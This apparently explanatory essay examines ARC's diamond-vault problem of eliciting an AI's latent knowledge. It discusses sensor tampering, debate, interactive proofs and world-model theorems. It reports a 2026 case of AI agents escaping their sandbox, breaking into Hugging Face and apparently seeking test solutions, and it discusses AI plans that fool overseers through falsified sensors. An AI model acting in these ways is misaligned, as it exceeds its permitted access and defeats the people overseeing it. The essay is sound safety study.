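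They described the contest between forgers and forensic tools as a cat-and-mouse game, and relied partly on the hope that a convincing forgery would take too long to make. *Improving the Security of Visual Challenges* returned to the problem of attackers who re-create the correct code. It proposed new detection methods and visual challenges, and reported good results against more skilled forgers.

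A time limit is a reasonable defence against a human thief with a laptop, but a weaker one against an AI that may work much faster than the people who set the limit. The method also fails if the attacker controls the verifier, which Valente and Cárdenas explicitly assume to be sound. In the vault, somebody would have to keep the verifier away from the AI that runs everything else. Even a perfect result shows only that the footage is live. If a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake, a working camera will still show the right code beside it.

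### Looking for disagreement and proposing experiments

One reader of ARC's problem suggested using the AI to find weaknesses in the sensors. Suppose there are ten sensors and the AI can hack all of them. The owner tells it to find the simplest actions that make nine sensors agree and one disagree. Hacking one sensor is probably simpler than hacking nine, so the sensor that disagrees is probably the hacked one. Engineers study how the AI hacked it, fix the weakness and repeat this until the AI can no longer hack any of the sensors.

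This exercise would find many ordinary faults, and security teams already hire people to attack their own systems for much the same reason. But it works only if engineers can understand each attack, and the vault is useful mainly because it finds plans that people cannot understand. If nine sensors share a network, hacking those nine may also be simpler than hacking the tenth. The exercise would also miss a theft that leaves all ten sensors in agreement, such as the swap for a good fake, because it looks only for disagreement.

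In the online discussion of ARC's report, a participant made a more ambitious proposal. The AI would have an extra output that suggests experiments. It would score well for suggesting an experiment that the owner understands and can carry out, but whose result she confidently predicts wrong. If the predicted video looks good but the AI expects to find such an experiment, she would reject the plan. The participant doubted that any tampering could escape every experiment of this kind, because a difference in the world should affect something that someone could observe.

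Others replied that a very capable AI could always find experiments whose results would surprise her, even if the diamond were safe. It might know, for example, that a mixture of 1,000 chemicals would produce proteins that copy themselves, when she expected nothing to happen. Her surprise would come from her limited knowledge of chemistry, but it would lead her to reject a good plan. If she allows only experiments she understands well, she will reject fewer good plans but miss some tampering. Exposing a very good fake diamond might take an imaging technique she has never heard of.

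Another objection was that the experiment might itself interfere with the sensors, so that the owner finds tampering that was not there before she started. The participant who proposed the method accepted this as a problem, because the method does not distinguish whether the AI has already tricked her from whether it could trick her afterwards. In the most extreme reply, the vault kills the person running the experiment and something else sends back the results, so no experiment would reveal the tampering.

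The participant was right that a missing diamond must make a difference somewhere. But to detect that difference, the owner has to think of an experiment that would reveal it, or understand one that somebody suggests, and then receive the true result. This may not be hard for a diamond. She could take the stone out of the building and have a jeweller examine it. If she picks the jeweller at random on the day, a thief would have to deceive or bribe every jeweller in town. She has no comparable test for the larger problem behind ARC's story, which is whether people are really as happy as the cameras show.

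Experiments also come later than the reporter's answer would. ARC wants to question the AI before the vault carries out a plan, but an experiment on the diamond shows the owner what has already happened to it. She can still use the result to improve the next plan, if she can accept losing a diamond.

### What another company's logs showed

A 2026 case shows how much people can learn from independent records about what AI systems have done. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reviewed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to The Hacker News's *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed these actions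 from its own logs and from agent logs that investigators recovered from an outside system.

The records showed about two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company inferred that the agents had been trying to steal the solutions to their test instead of solving it, though logs are better evidence of actions than of aims. Neither the records nor the inference depended on an agent answering questions honestly. OpenAI had some evidence of its own, since its technical report describes how it detected and investigated unexpected behaviour. Hugging Face's logs added a source that OpenAI did not control.

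Outsiders also found activity that had attracted less attention. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times version of the report, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), added that researchers had found no evidence of a breach at that time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers said the activity seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

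This is somewhat encouraging for the diamond's owner, but her position is harder. If Hugging Face read the agents' aim correctly, they were after test solutions and would not have been rewarded for clean logs at Hugging Face. The vault AI's plans are scored on what the owner's channels show. Logs of its actions would be much less reliable if its score depended on them and it could change them. The agents also spent days inside Hugging Face, so they may have been able to alter some of the logs that later helped establish what they had done. A copy of the logs that nobody inside the network can alter would be safer.

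### Whether to rely on the sensors

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many sensors, including cameras that watch one another. But they decline to rely on them, for the same two reasons they decline to rely on attentive viewers. They want methods that work in the worst case, and they think it dangerous to need ever more protection from one's own vault. They would prefer that powerful AI systems not look for plans to fool people at all.

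The first reason describes what ARC wants from its research and is not evidence that sensors fail in practice. But the mathematics supports it on one point, because every positive result above needs a limit on the number of false channels, and a limit that holds for this year's AI may not hold for a more capable successor. The second reason seems stronger. A new sensor makes successful tampering rarer, but the search still gives the highest score to any plan that gets past all the sensors.

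Security engineers tend to assume that any single safeguard may fail, so they combine several. Valente and Cárdenas present their random codes as an addition to existing protections. One lesson OpenAI drew from the Hugging Face incident, in its technical report of August 2026, is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another. Under this approach, the vault's owner would combine scales, cameras, outside inspectors and logs, and perhaps other AI systems that check the first. She would treat the AI's own report as one more piece of evidence and would not rely on any single AI's word for the diamond's safety.

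If the owner has good reason to believe that more than half of her sensors are safe from the AI's tampering, and those sensors measure the right things, she can learn whether the diamond is safe without an honest AI. In that case, the word "only" in Alexander's conclusion is false for her vault. If the AI can falsify everything that reaches her, combining sources doesn't help, and she has no better reason to believe the AI's answers than its pictures.

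Most real owners would probably be somewhere between these positions, with some channels that the AI cannot easily reach but no reliable count of them. Such an owner can still reduce her risk by adding a sensor with its own wiring or an inspector whom the AI cannot anticipate, although she cannot say by how much. An honest report from the AI would be most useful to her where these checks cannot show what has happened to the diamond, provided that the AI knows.

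## Does the AI know what the human cannot see?

Alexander stipulates that the AI knows whether the picture is genuine, whereas ARC infers this knowledge from the predictor's correct forecasts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the inference with a predictor that works as a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by probabilities. One variable might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. The predictor uses the video so far and the planned actions to calculate probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the variables between its inputs and the predicted video must reflect the tampering.

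But a forecast can also be correct for other reasons. Suppose there are 100 break-ins. In 40 of them the thief fails, in 30 he takes the diamond in plain view, and in 30 he takes it behind a photo taped over the lens. Four predictors would then do as follows:

| What the predictor takes into account | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always forecasts a diamond) | 70 |
| Thefts but not photos | 70 |
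| Thefts and photos | 100 |
| Photos, and thefts only when there is no photo | 100 |

The first predictor gets all 30 photo cases right without representing anything about them, so a single correct forecast of a tampered picture is weak evidence of knowledge. ARC's inference requires a record of correct forecasts across thefts with and without photos, because a predictor that ignored either would make mistakes.

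The fourth predictor also has a perfect record, but it never works out what happened to the diamond once a photo covers the lens. It doesn't need to, since the video will be the same either way. So the forecasts support only the claim that the AI knows about the photo, not premise 3, that the AI knows whether the diamond is safe.

That may be enough for the owner. Christiano and colleagues point out that she could avoid tampering plans by asking whether the video shows what is happening. She would also reject a few plans that cover the lens but leave the diamond alone, which is a small loss. Sometimes the predictor does have to keep track of the diamond. In one of ARC's examples, a robber puts up a fake screen that rips after he has gone, so predicting the later frames correctly depends on what is behind it.

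The swap for an identical-looking fake is a harder case, because a predictor that missed it completely would still forecast every frame correctly.

### When a model counts as knowing better

Without a formal definition of knowledge, Christiano and colleagues require an argument for three things to show that a training method has failed:

- *The model understands the question.* It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
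- *Its answer is unambiguously wrong.* The question should be about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the situation should not be a borderline case.
- *It knows that the answer is wrong.* This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while its answer denies that the event happened.

A longer list in the same report adds a causal requirement. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably correlate with the fact in question, and the model must predict better because of it. The predictor that always forecasts a diamond has no such feature. The predictor that checks for photos first has a feature for the photo, but none for a theft hidden behind the photo.

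Christiano and colleagues offer the longer list as strong signs of knowledge, not necessary conditions. They leave the final decision to human judgement, and would count it as progress if a training method failed only in cases where people could argue about what the AI knew. This approach works for finding flaws in training methods, because the critic can choose a clear case. It helps the vault's owner less, because she has one particular AI and needs to find out whether it meets the conditions.

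### What the theorems about world models prove

There is also a more general argument that capable systems must model their surroundings. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of it for agents that cope well with change. Their result concerns an agent's regret, which is the value it loses by not following the best possible policy. If an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of distributional shifts (changes in how some part of the environment behaves), it must have learned an approximate causal model of what affects what in its environment and with what probabilities. If the agent's choices are always the best possible, the model is exact.

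In a toy case, an agent can guard either the door or the window, and a thief uses the door with probability *p*. An experimenter then changes the building so that, with probability *q*, the thief has to use the window. The thief now uses the door with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. The best agent guards the door as long as that probability is above one half, and otherwise guards the window. If an agent switches to the window at *q* = 0.375, it is acting as though *p* were 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

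Suppose *p* is 0.8 but the agent acts as though it were 0.9. It then switches too late, at about *q* = 0.44. Just before it switches, it is 11 percentage points less likely to catch the thief than the best agent. An agent with low regret at every *q* can therefore be only slightly wrong about *p*, and anyone who watches where it switches can work out the *p* it is using. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policies under many shifts reveal its causal model in a similar way.

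*General agents contain world models* (2025), which the two wrote with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, has a related result for agents that pursue goals over several steps. If an agent does nearly as well as possible on a large and varied set of simple goals, such as bringing the environment into a desired state, its policy must contain an accurate predictive model of the environment. Someone could recover this model by giving the agent different goals and observing its actions.

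This theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but the vault's sensors may not show it everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. It also requires less generality, since the agent only has to achieve long-range goals made up of two subgoals.

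These results support ARC's view that a very capable AI has a good model of the world, but their assumptions don't fully fit the vault. Nobody can test a real AI on every shift. The 2024 theorem requires that the agent's decisions affect nothing in the environment except its own score. This is true of a weather forecaster but not of an AI that operates a building, although Friedl and colleagues mention a partial extension to such cases. The best decision must also depend on the environment in the right way. If an agent gets the same score whether it guards a diamond or a perfect fake, it can perform flawlessly without modelling the difference.

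Even an AI that meets all the assumptions may not know a particular fact. The theorems concern how an environment works, so they might guarantee that the AI's model includes the effect of taping a photo to a lens, but not that the AI knows there is a photo on this lens tonight. The model is also only approximate. If its probabilities can be off by 0.001, it may assign zero probability to a trick that thieves use one time in ten thousand. More generally, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, only those that matter for its purpose.

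### Honest answers that are false

Friedl and colleagues use the 2024 theorem to work out when an honest AI would also be truthful. They distinguish the true model of the environment from the AI's own model, which represents its beliefs. Let *Y* be the fact that the owner asks about, and let *o* be everything the AI observes. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every other possible answer *z*,

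P_AI(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_AI(*Y* = *z* | *o*)

where P_AI is the probability in the AI's own model. An honest answer is thus the AI's best guess, however unsure the AI is. An AI that is 51% sure that the diamond is safe will honestly answer yes, and so will one that is 99.9% sure. The owner would do better to ask for the probability, which would require a different definition of honesty, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge.

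Two football referees illustrate two kinds of honest mistake. The first relies on linesmen who are right about offside 99% of the time, but today they are wrong. He repeats what they told him, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks somebody has bribed them, so he ignores them and makes the wrong call. The first referee lacked information, while the second had enough information but a bad model of the world.

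Their Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which an AI makes neither mistake. First, the AI must be in a position to guess correctly, meaning that any observations it could receive leave only one possible answer. Second, its regret must be below a certain threshold. The 2024 theorem then implies that the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most about *cδ*, where *δ* is its regret and *c* is a constant that depends on the environment. The correct answer has a true probability of 1, so the AI gives it a probability of at least about 1 − *cδ*. Once *cδ* is below one half, the correct answer is always the AI's best guess, and its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. If *c* were 20, a regret below 0.025 would be enough.

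Friedl and colleagues prove that the first condition amounts to certainty, which is stricter than the word "guess" suggests. If the AI's observations leave even a 1% chance that the diamond is gone, the theorem doesn't apply. An AI with an accurate model would still be right in 99% of such cases, which might be good enough for guarding a diamond.

The theorem shows that an AI's honest answers will be true, but not that the AI will be honest. Friedl and colleagues also prove that correct feedback during training does not guarantee honesty.

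### The jammed wind gauge

The paper's main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a weather station's reports. It learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". Its score depends on the actual weather, which people check against a different station. A capable AI will therefore stop repeating the gauge's reading and answer from how often there is wind in general, or from what the other measurements suggest.

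Suppose there is wind on 70% of days, a working gauge is right 99% of the time, and the other measurements don't help. An AI that knows the gauge is jammed learns nothing from the reading, so its best guess is "wind" every day, which is an honest answer but wrong on 30% of days.

An AI that doesn't know about the jam and trusts the gauge completely will give wind a probability of about 2% after reading "no wind". Its best guess is "no wind" every day. This AI is equally honest and reads the gauge correctly, but it is wrong about the weather on 70% of days.

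Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI learns of the jam. In their framework, an agent is a rule that takes a shift in the environment as its input and returns a policy, so it always knows what has changed. The example therefore shows what a capable AI would do once it knew about the jam, but not how it would find out.

The AI might work out for itself that the gauge is jammed. If each day's weather is independent of the previous day's, a working gauge would show "no wind" ten days in a row only about seven times in a million. An AI that initially put the chance of a jam at 5% would be almost certain of one after those ten days. But a thief who controlled the gauge could send readings that vary as the real weather does, and the AI would not have this clue.

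### When a thief deceives the AI too

The AI also relies on cameras and sensors that can be hacked. If a thief replays old footage and the AI has no other sign of him, it will be as wrong about the diamond as the owner is. It will still predict the video correctly, because the replay shows what it expects. Christiano and colleagues discuss a proposal in which a person tries out tricks on the vault and then labels what really happened. They acknowledge that some tricks may fool the AI as well, in which case a reporter that translates the AI's conclusions perfectly will give the wrong answer.

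The AI is better placed to know about tampering when it does the tampering itself, because the predictor receives the vault's planned actions as an input. Suppose one plan covers the lens during a theft and another leaves it uncovered, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond under the first plan and an empty pedestal under the second. If it can do this for many pairs of plans, it very probably represents what covering the lens does.

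This reasoning fits ARC's vault better than Alexander's. An AI that learns by trial and error may repeat whatever lever movements earned it a reward. For example, the simulated robot of 2017 that only appeared to grasp an object did not need to represent the difference between grasping it and appearing to, because the judges' approval depended only on what they saw.

Premise 2 of the vault argument, that any channel may be false, conflicts with premise 3, that the AI knows. If a thief can fool every combination of sensors, and the AI has only those sensors, it has no basis for guessing correctly. To know more than the owner, it needs a source the thief has not falsified, such as a record of its own actions, or the ability to find signs of tampering in the shared data that she would miss. Alexander's AI could perhaps have stopped the thief with the photo easily, so it had presumably detected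 him, but a better thief might fool it too.

### Whether an AI has beliefs

So far, "knowing" has meant having an internal state that tracks a fact and helps the AI make correct forecasts. Some people would refuse to call this belief, let alone knowledge. Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief. Some identify a belief with a representation inside the believer, others with a pattern of behaviour. Language models raise a further doubt, since a model could write "the diamond is safe" because people often write such sentences, without having any internal state that tracks the diamond.

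The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have examined what would count as a belief in such a model. In a 2023 paper, they rejected the argument that language models cannot have beliefs because they are trained only to predict text. They replied that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, which is close to ARC's argument about the predictor.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, published in 2024, they proposed four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like:

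- *Accuracy*: it generally matches the facts.
- *Coherence*: it does not, for instance, treat the diamond as both safe and gone.
- *Uniformity*: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state to produce its output.

A state that tracks the photo on the lens and changes the forecast meets the requirement of use, which is close to ARC's causal requirement. Experiments are needed to test whether it meets the other requirements. Some experiments use probes, which are small classifiers designed to read facts from a model's internal activity.

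A state in the AI that reliably tracks tampering would be useful to the owner even if it isn't a belief in the full human sense. Friedl and colleagues similarly represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model without attributing a mind or consciousness to the AI.

But their definition of honesty does depend on coherence, because it assumes the AI gives each possible answer a single probability. If one part of a network treats the diamond as safe and another treats it as gone, the AI may have no single best guess, and then no answer would count as honest or dishonest.

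### An AI that tracks atoms instead of diamonds

An AI might have a coherent model that contains nothing corresponding to a diamond. This is called *ontology mismatch*. For example, the predictor might record the position of each of the roughly 5 × 10²³ carbon atoms in a 10-gram diamond without having any variable for the diamond itself. These positions determine where the diamond is, but the predictor may never have computed its location.

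ARC replies that a reporter could translate between the AI's description of the world and the owner's. In a simple version, the predictor records what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A short procedure can go through the points, find the diamond and check which of these places it is in. An AI that tracks only atoms would also need a rule for recognising a diamond, such as looking for a particular regular arrangement of carbon atoms.

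Christiano and colleagues do not expect real mismatches to be this neat. One of their examples is an AI that makes long-term predictions using unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about models whose workings people would not recognise as concepts at all.

The more work a translation takes, the less natural it is to say that the AI already knew the answer. In chess, the rules and the current position determine who would win with perfect play, but a person can know both without knowing who would win. The theorems about world models do not remove this difficulty, because they show only that an agent's policy contains enough information for a model, not that the agent has drawn every conclusion from that information.

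ARC reduces the problem by asking only for answers that would be clear to someone who understood the situation. Suppose somebody replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time within a minute. People can disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but something has clearly happened to it. Similarly, an AI that tracks atoms could distinguish a diamond that stayed on its pedestal from one that a robber swapped for a fake, even if it had no concept of a diamond.

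Some human concepts are so confused that it isn't clear what an honest answer about them would be. For example, people might believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes the flu, while the AI's model contains viruses instead. ARC leaves such cases out. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model, but they avoid the whole issue by assuming that the AI and its developers use the same variables.

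### Finding an interpretation that fits any answer

Translation also faces a logical objection. A reporter is in effect a dictionary that connects human words with states of the predictor. If people can check a dictionary only against their own answers, they may find one that makes almost any set of answers true.

Suppose the predictor has 20 internal units, each either on or off, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. People answer the question "Is the diamond safe?" for 100 scenes, each of which produces a different pattern. Even if they answer by tossing a coin, a vast number of rules match the patterns to their answers perfectly, and for any pattern outside the 100, exactly half of those rules give the answer yes. A rule's agreement with the 100 answers therefore doesn't show that it captures what the predictor represents about the diamond. Similarly, by Gödel's completeness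 theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes all of them true.

Allowing only simple rules excludes almost all of these, but a simple rule can still be the wrong one. For example, an unlabeled diagram of the solar system could pass for an early model of the atom, because the two have much the same structure.

A stronger reply is to test what a state does. Suppose engineers find a state they think represents the photo on the lens. They switch it off, change nothing else and run the forecast again. If they are right, and the predictor also represents the theft, it should now forecast an empty pedestal. A rule that merely happened to fit people's answers would give no reason to expect that change. Engineers could also trace the state back through training to see what it responded to when it first appeared.

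These tests define what it means for the predictor to represent the photo, without depending on anyone's choice of dictionary. But to run them, engineers must find the right states in a very large network and alter them one at a time. An owner who sees only the reporter's answers can't do this, and a reporter that has agreed with her on every scene so far may still be wrong about the next one.

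## Can a weaker checker test the AI's answer without trusting it?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A person who can't factor a very large number can still multiply two proposed factors to see whether they give that number, no matter who proposed them or why. If "the diamond is safe" were this kind of answer, the owner could check it without first settling whether the AI is honest or what its internal states mean.

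### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Suppose the AI multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a grid of numbers with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports that the product is C. Computing C by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer with far less computation. The owner tosses a coin 10,000 times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times *r*. If C is correct, the two always match. Each of the three products multiplies a matrix by a single list, so the test takes only about 300 million multiplications.

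For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 instead of 50. If the coins give *r* = (0, 1), the owner gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so she knows C is wrong. The list (1, 1) would also reveal the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) would miss it because they leave out the second column of C, where the error is.

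In a grid of any size, each check misses an error at most half the time. To see why, suppose the coin for a column with a wrong entry is tossed last. That coin decides whether the column counts, and counting it changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error. The results can't match both with and without the column, so at least one side of the coin exposes the error. The chance that twenty independent checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For the large grids, the twenty checks take about 6 billion multiplications, well under 1% of the original work.

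The AI must commit to C before the owner tosses her coins. If it knew *r* in advance, it could put its errors in the columns that *r* leaves out.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier tests a claim by questioning a powerful prover. If the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules will convince the verifier. If it is false, any prover, however clever or dishonest, has at most a small chance of convincing the verifier.

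A colour-blind woman, for example, can test a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him and asks whether she did. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. If she repeats the test twenty times and he is right every time, she can be confident that the colours differ even though she can't see the difference herself.

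Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that this method lets a verifier with modest computing power check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, she could check that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game of limited length, although she could explore only a tiny fraction of the possible games. She doesn't have to trust the prover, though he may need enormous computing power to answer her questions.

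### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can also write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The checking program is far simpler than an AI that discovers proofs, but it rejects any step that doesn't follow.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results, some with such proofs and some without. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credited them to an internal model that the public could not use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* described 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

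A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. A complete Lean version of the faulty argument could not have passed the computer's check, but without one, somebody had to find the wrong sign by reading closely.

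Few people can do that for hundreds of papers. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the majority that had not been formalized. OpenAI had formalized all the results in an earlier release, in August. That release covered ten problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that its Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof.

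When a computer checks a Lean proof, it certifies only the statement in the code, so people still have to check that the code matches the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that its Lean code did not correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Even so, readers could not rely on the Lean check to verify the written proof.

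DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a broader objection in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing its proof, and that a flood of machine-made proofs uses up the attention this requires. They may be right about mathematics as a shared body of understanding, but the vault's owner would be content to know that the diamond is safe without knowing why. A mechanical check can give her that kind of assurance about a theorem.

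### The checker needs a sound fact about the world

Freivalds' test works because the owner has all three matrices, which determine whether the claim is true, and she lacks only the time to do the multiplication. But nothing she has determines whether the diamond is on its pedestal.

No series of questions to the AI can help the owner tell whether the diamond is safe if her channels would carry exactly the same data either way. Suppose she designs an interactive test that an honest AI passes 99% of the time when the diamond is safe. If the diamond is gone but her channels carry the same data, a dishonest AI can work out how the honest one would have answered and give the same replies. She receives the same messages with the same probabilities, so the false claim also passes 99% of the time.

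The ball test can establish a fact about two physical objects because the woman handles them herself and so knows for certain whether she swapped them. If she were moving them by remote control and watching a video feed that her friend could edit, his correct answers would prove nothing about the balls' colours.

A proof becomes useful again if the owner has one reliable source of data. Suppose the vault has scales that the AI cannot reach, and they send her ten million raw readings that she can't interpret. The AI gives her a calculation, based on those readings and known physical laws, to show that a 10-gram object was on the pedestal all night. She can check the calculation without trusting the AI, though she still has to trust the scales and the physics.

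Engineers can also establish facts about the predictor itself if they have an accurate copy of the numbers that define it. For example, they can prove whether a particular internal unit switches on during a forecast, because that depends only on arithmetic. But such a proof doesn't establish whether the unit represents a stolen diamond.

### Two AIs argue before a human judge

Debate is a method for getting more out of the facts that a person can judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the recursive form, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take as their starting point, a debate runs as follows:

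1. One AI answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. A second AI picks the claim that it says is false.
3. The first AI breaks that claim down in turn, and the two continue until they disagree about something simple enough for a person to judge.
4. The person decides who is right about it. The winner gets the reward, and training adjusts both AIs accordingly.

If each round splits the disputed claim in half, twenty rounds narrow an argument of about a million steps to a single step. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI has written a long program, and another AI says that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function's steps, and the second disputes the step that calls a library (a set of ready-made routines). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different.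 A human can quickly check which version is installed without reading the rest of the program.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use a debate to decide far harder questions than she could alone. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters may know that an argument is false but be unable to say where it goes wrong.

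### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. To refute this, the honest debater has to choose a range that contains one, and no known method can find such a range in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater will probably win, although both debaters know that his claim is false.

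This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. The judge can't solve it by accepting the bare objection that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same of any correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the problem also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

The proposed solution changes the second debater's role. A prover, Alice, still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability instead of picking out a false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob was and whether she got the direction right. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

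Suppose Alice offers five claims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each an 80% chance of being true, so he can reject her overall conclusion without contradicting himself. Alice will probably choose a true claim, for which his probability is off by only one fifth. If she does the same at the next level, his error there shrinks to about one in twenty-five, so she gains no advantage from a flaw that she can't find either.

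The guarantee has two parts, both about average rewards. Let ρ measure how fragile the argument is, so that if each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the claim they support has at most probability ρε of being wrong. Let *d* be the number of levels in the argument.

- *An honest Alice can win.* If she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and the argument is stable enough, she averages at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on almost every question, whatever Bob does.
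- *A dishonest Alice can't.* Against any strategy of hers, some Bob with moderately more computing power holds her average to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small margin.

For example, if ρ is 2 and *d* is 3, an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 0.0625. If she is right on only 60% of questions, she averages at most 0.0375 plus the margin. Someone running the training could therefore tell from her average reward whether the training had worked.

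Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a drug that two-thirds of all studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives a ρ of 4 however many studies there are. But a claim such as "no step of this plan touches the camera" is fragile, because one bad step makes it false. Splitting a million-step plan in half repeatedly takes twenty levels with a ρ of 2, so Alice's guaranteed reward falls to about one in two million. The bound on Bob's work grows with the inverse square of the margin he has to achieve. At that margin, reading the million steps would be less work. The vault's owner would want Alice to find a more stable argument, perhaps based on many overlapping tests, but there may not be one.

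An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability did not support the proof. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite several experiments in which language models debated and another language model judged, with positive signs that the debates led to more accurate judgements.

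All versions of debate end in a human judgement that has to be right. Two AIs could argue about a wiring diagram until the owner only has to check one cable, which helps her a great deal if she can walk over and look at it. But if the last question is whether a diamond appears in a frame of video, she will answer correctly and still not know whether the video is fake.

### Why ARC thinks that even successful debate is not enough

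Christiano and colleagues assume the best case for debate and for amplification, a related method in which people split a hard task among AI helpers until each piece is small enough for a human to evaluate. In this best case, the methods produce assistants who do research as well as they can and describe the results honestly. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to both methods, and the ones he considered most severe remain even under this assumption.

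The difficulty is that the vault's predictor acquired its knowledge through training adjustments that nobody had to understand, while the assistants have to extend human understanding by steps that people can follow, such as hypotheses, experiments and arguments. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge for the same effort, and sum up the worrying case as "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, which might cost much less to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

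The vault could then tamper with its sensors using a physical effect that neither debater can explain to the owner within her budget. Both might argue in good faith and agree that the diamond looks safe, because the best theory they can give her doesn't include that effect. The same limit would apply if they helped her label training examples for a reporter.

The objection depends on how much the owner can spend. ARC wants a method that costs only a little more than training the vault without safeguards, because it fears that somebody will otherwise deploy the cheaper machine. An owner who could pay for much more research might close the gap between prediction and explanation. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that closing the gap would be expensive, but they do not claim to have shown that it would be. They also suggest that people might learn to read a finished predictor much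 faster than they could have discovered what it contains. For a diamond in a room, the gap may be small, and debate could be enough.

### Scoring the AI's forecasts

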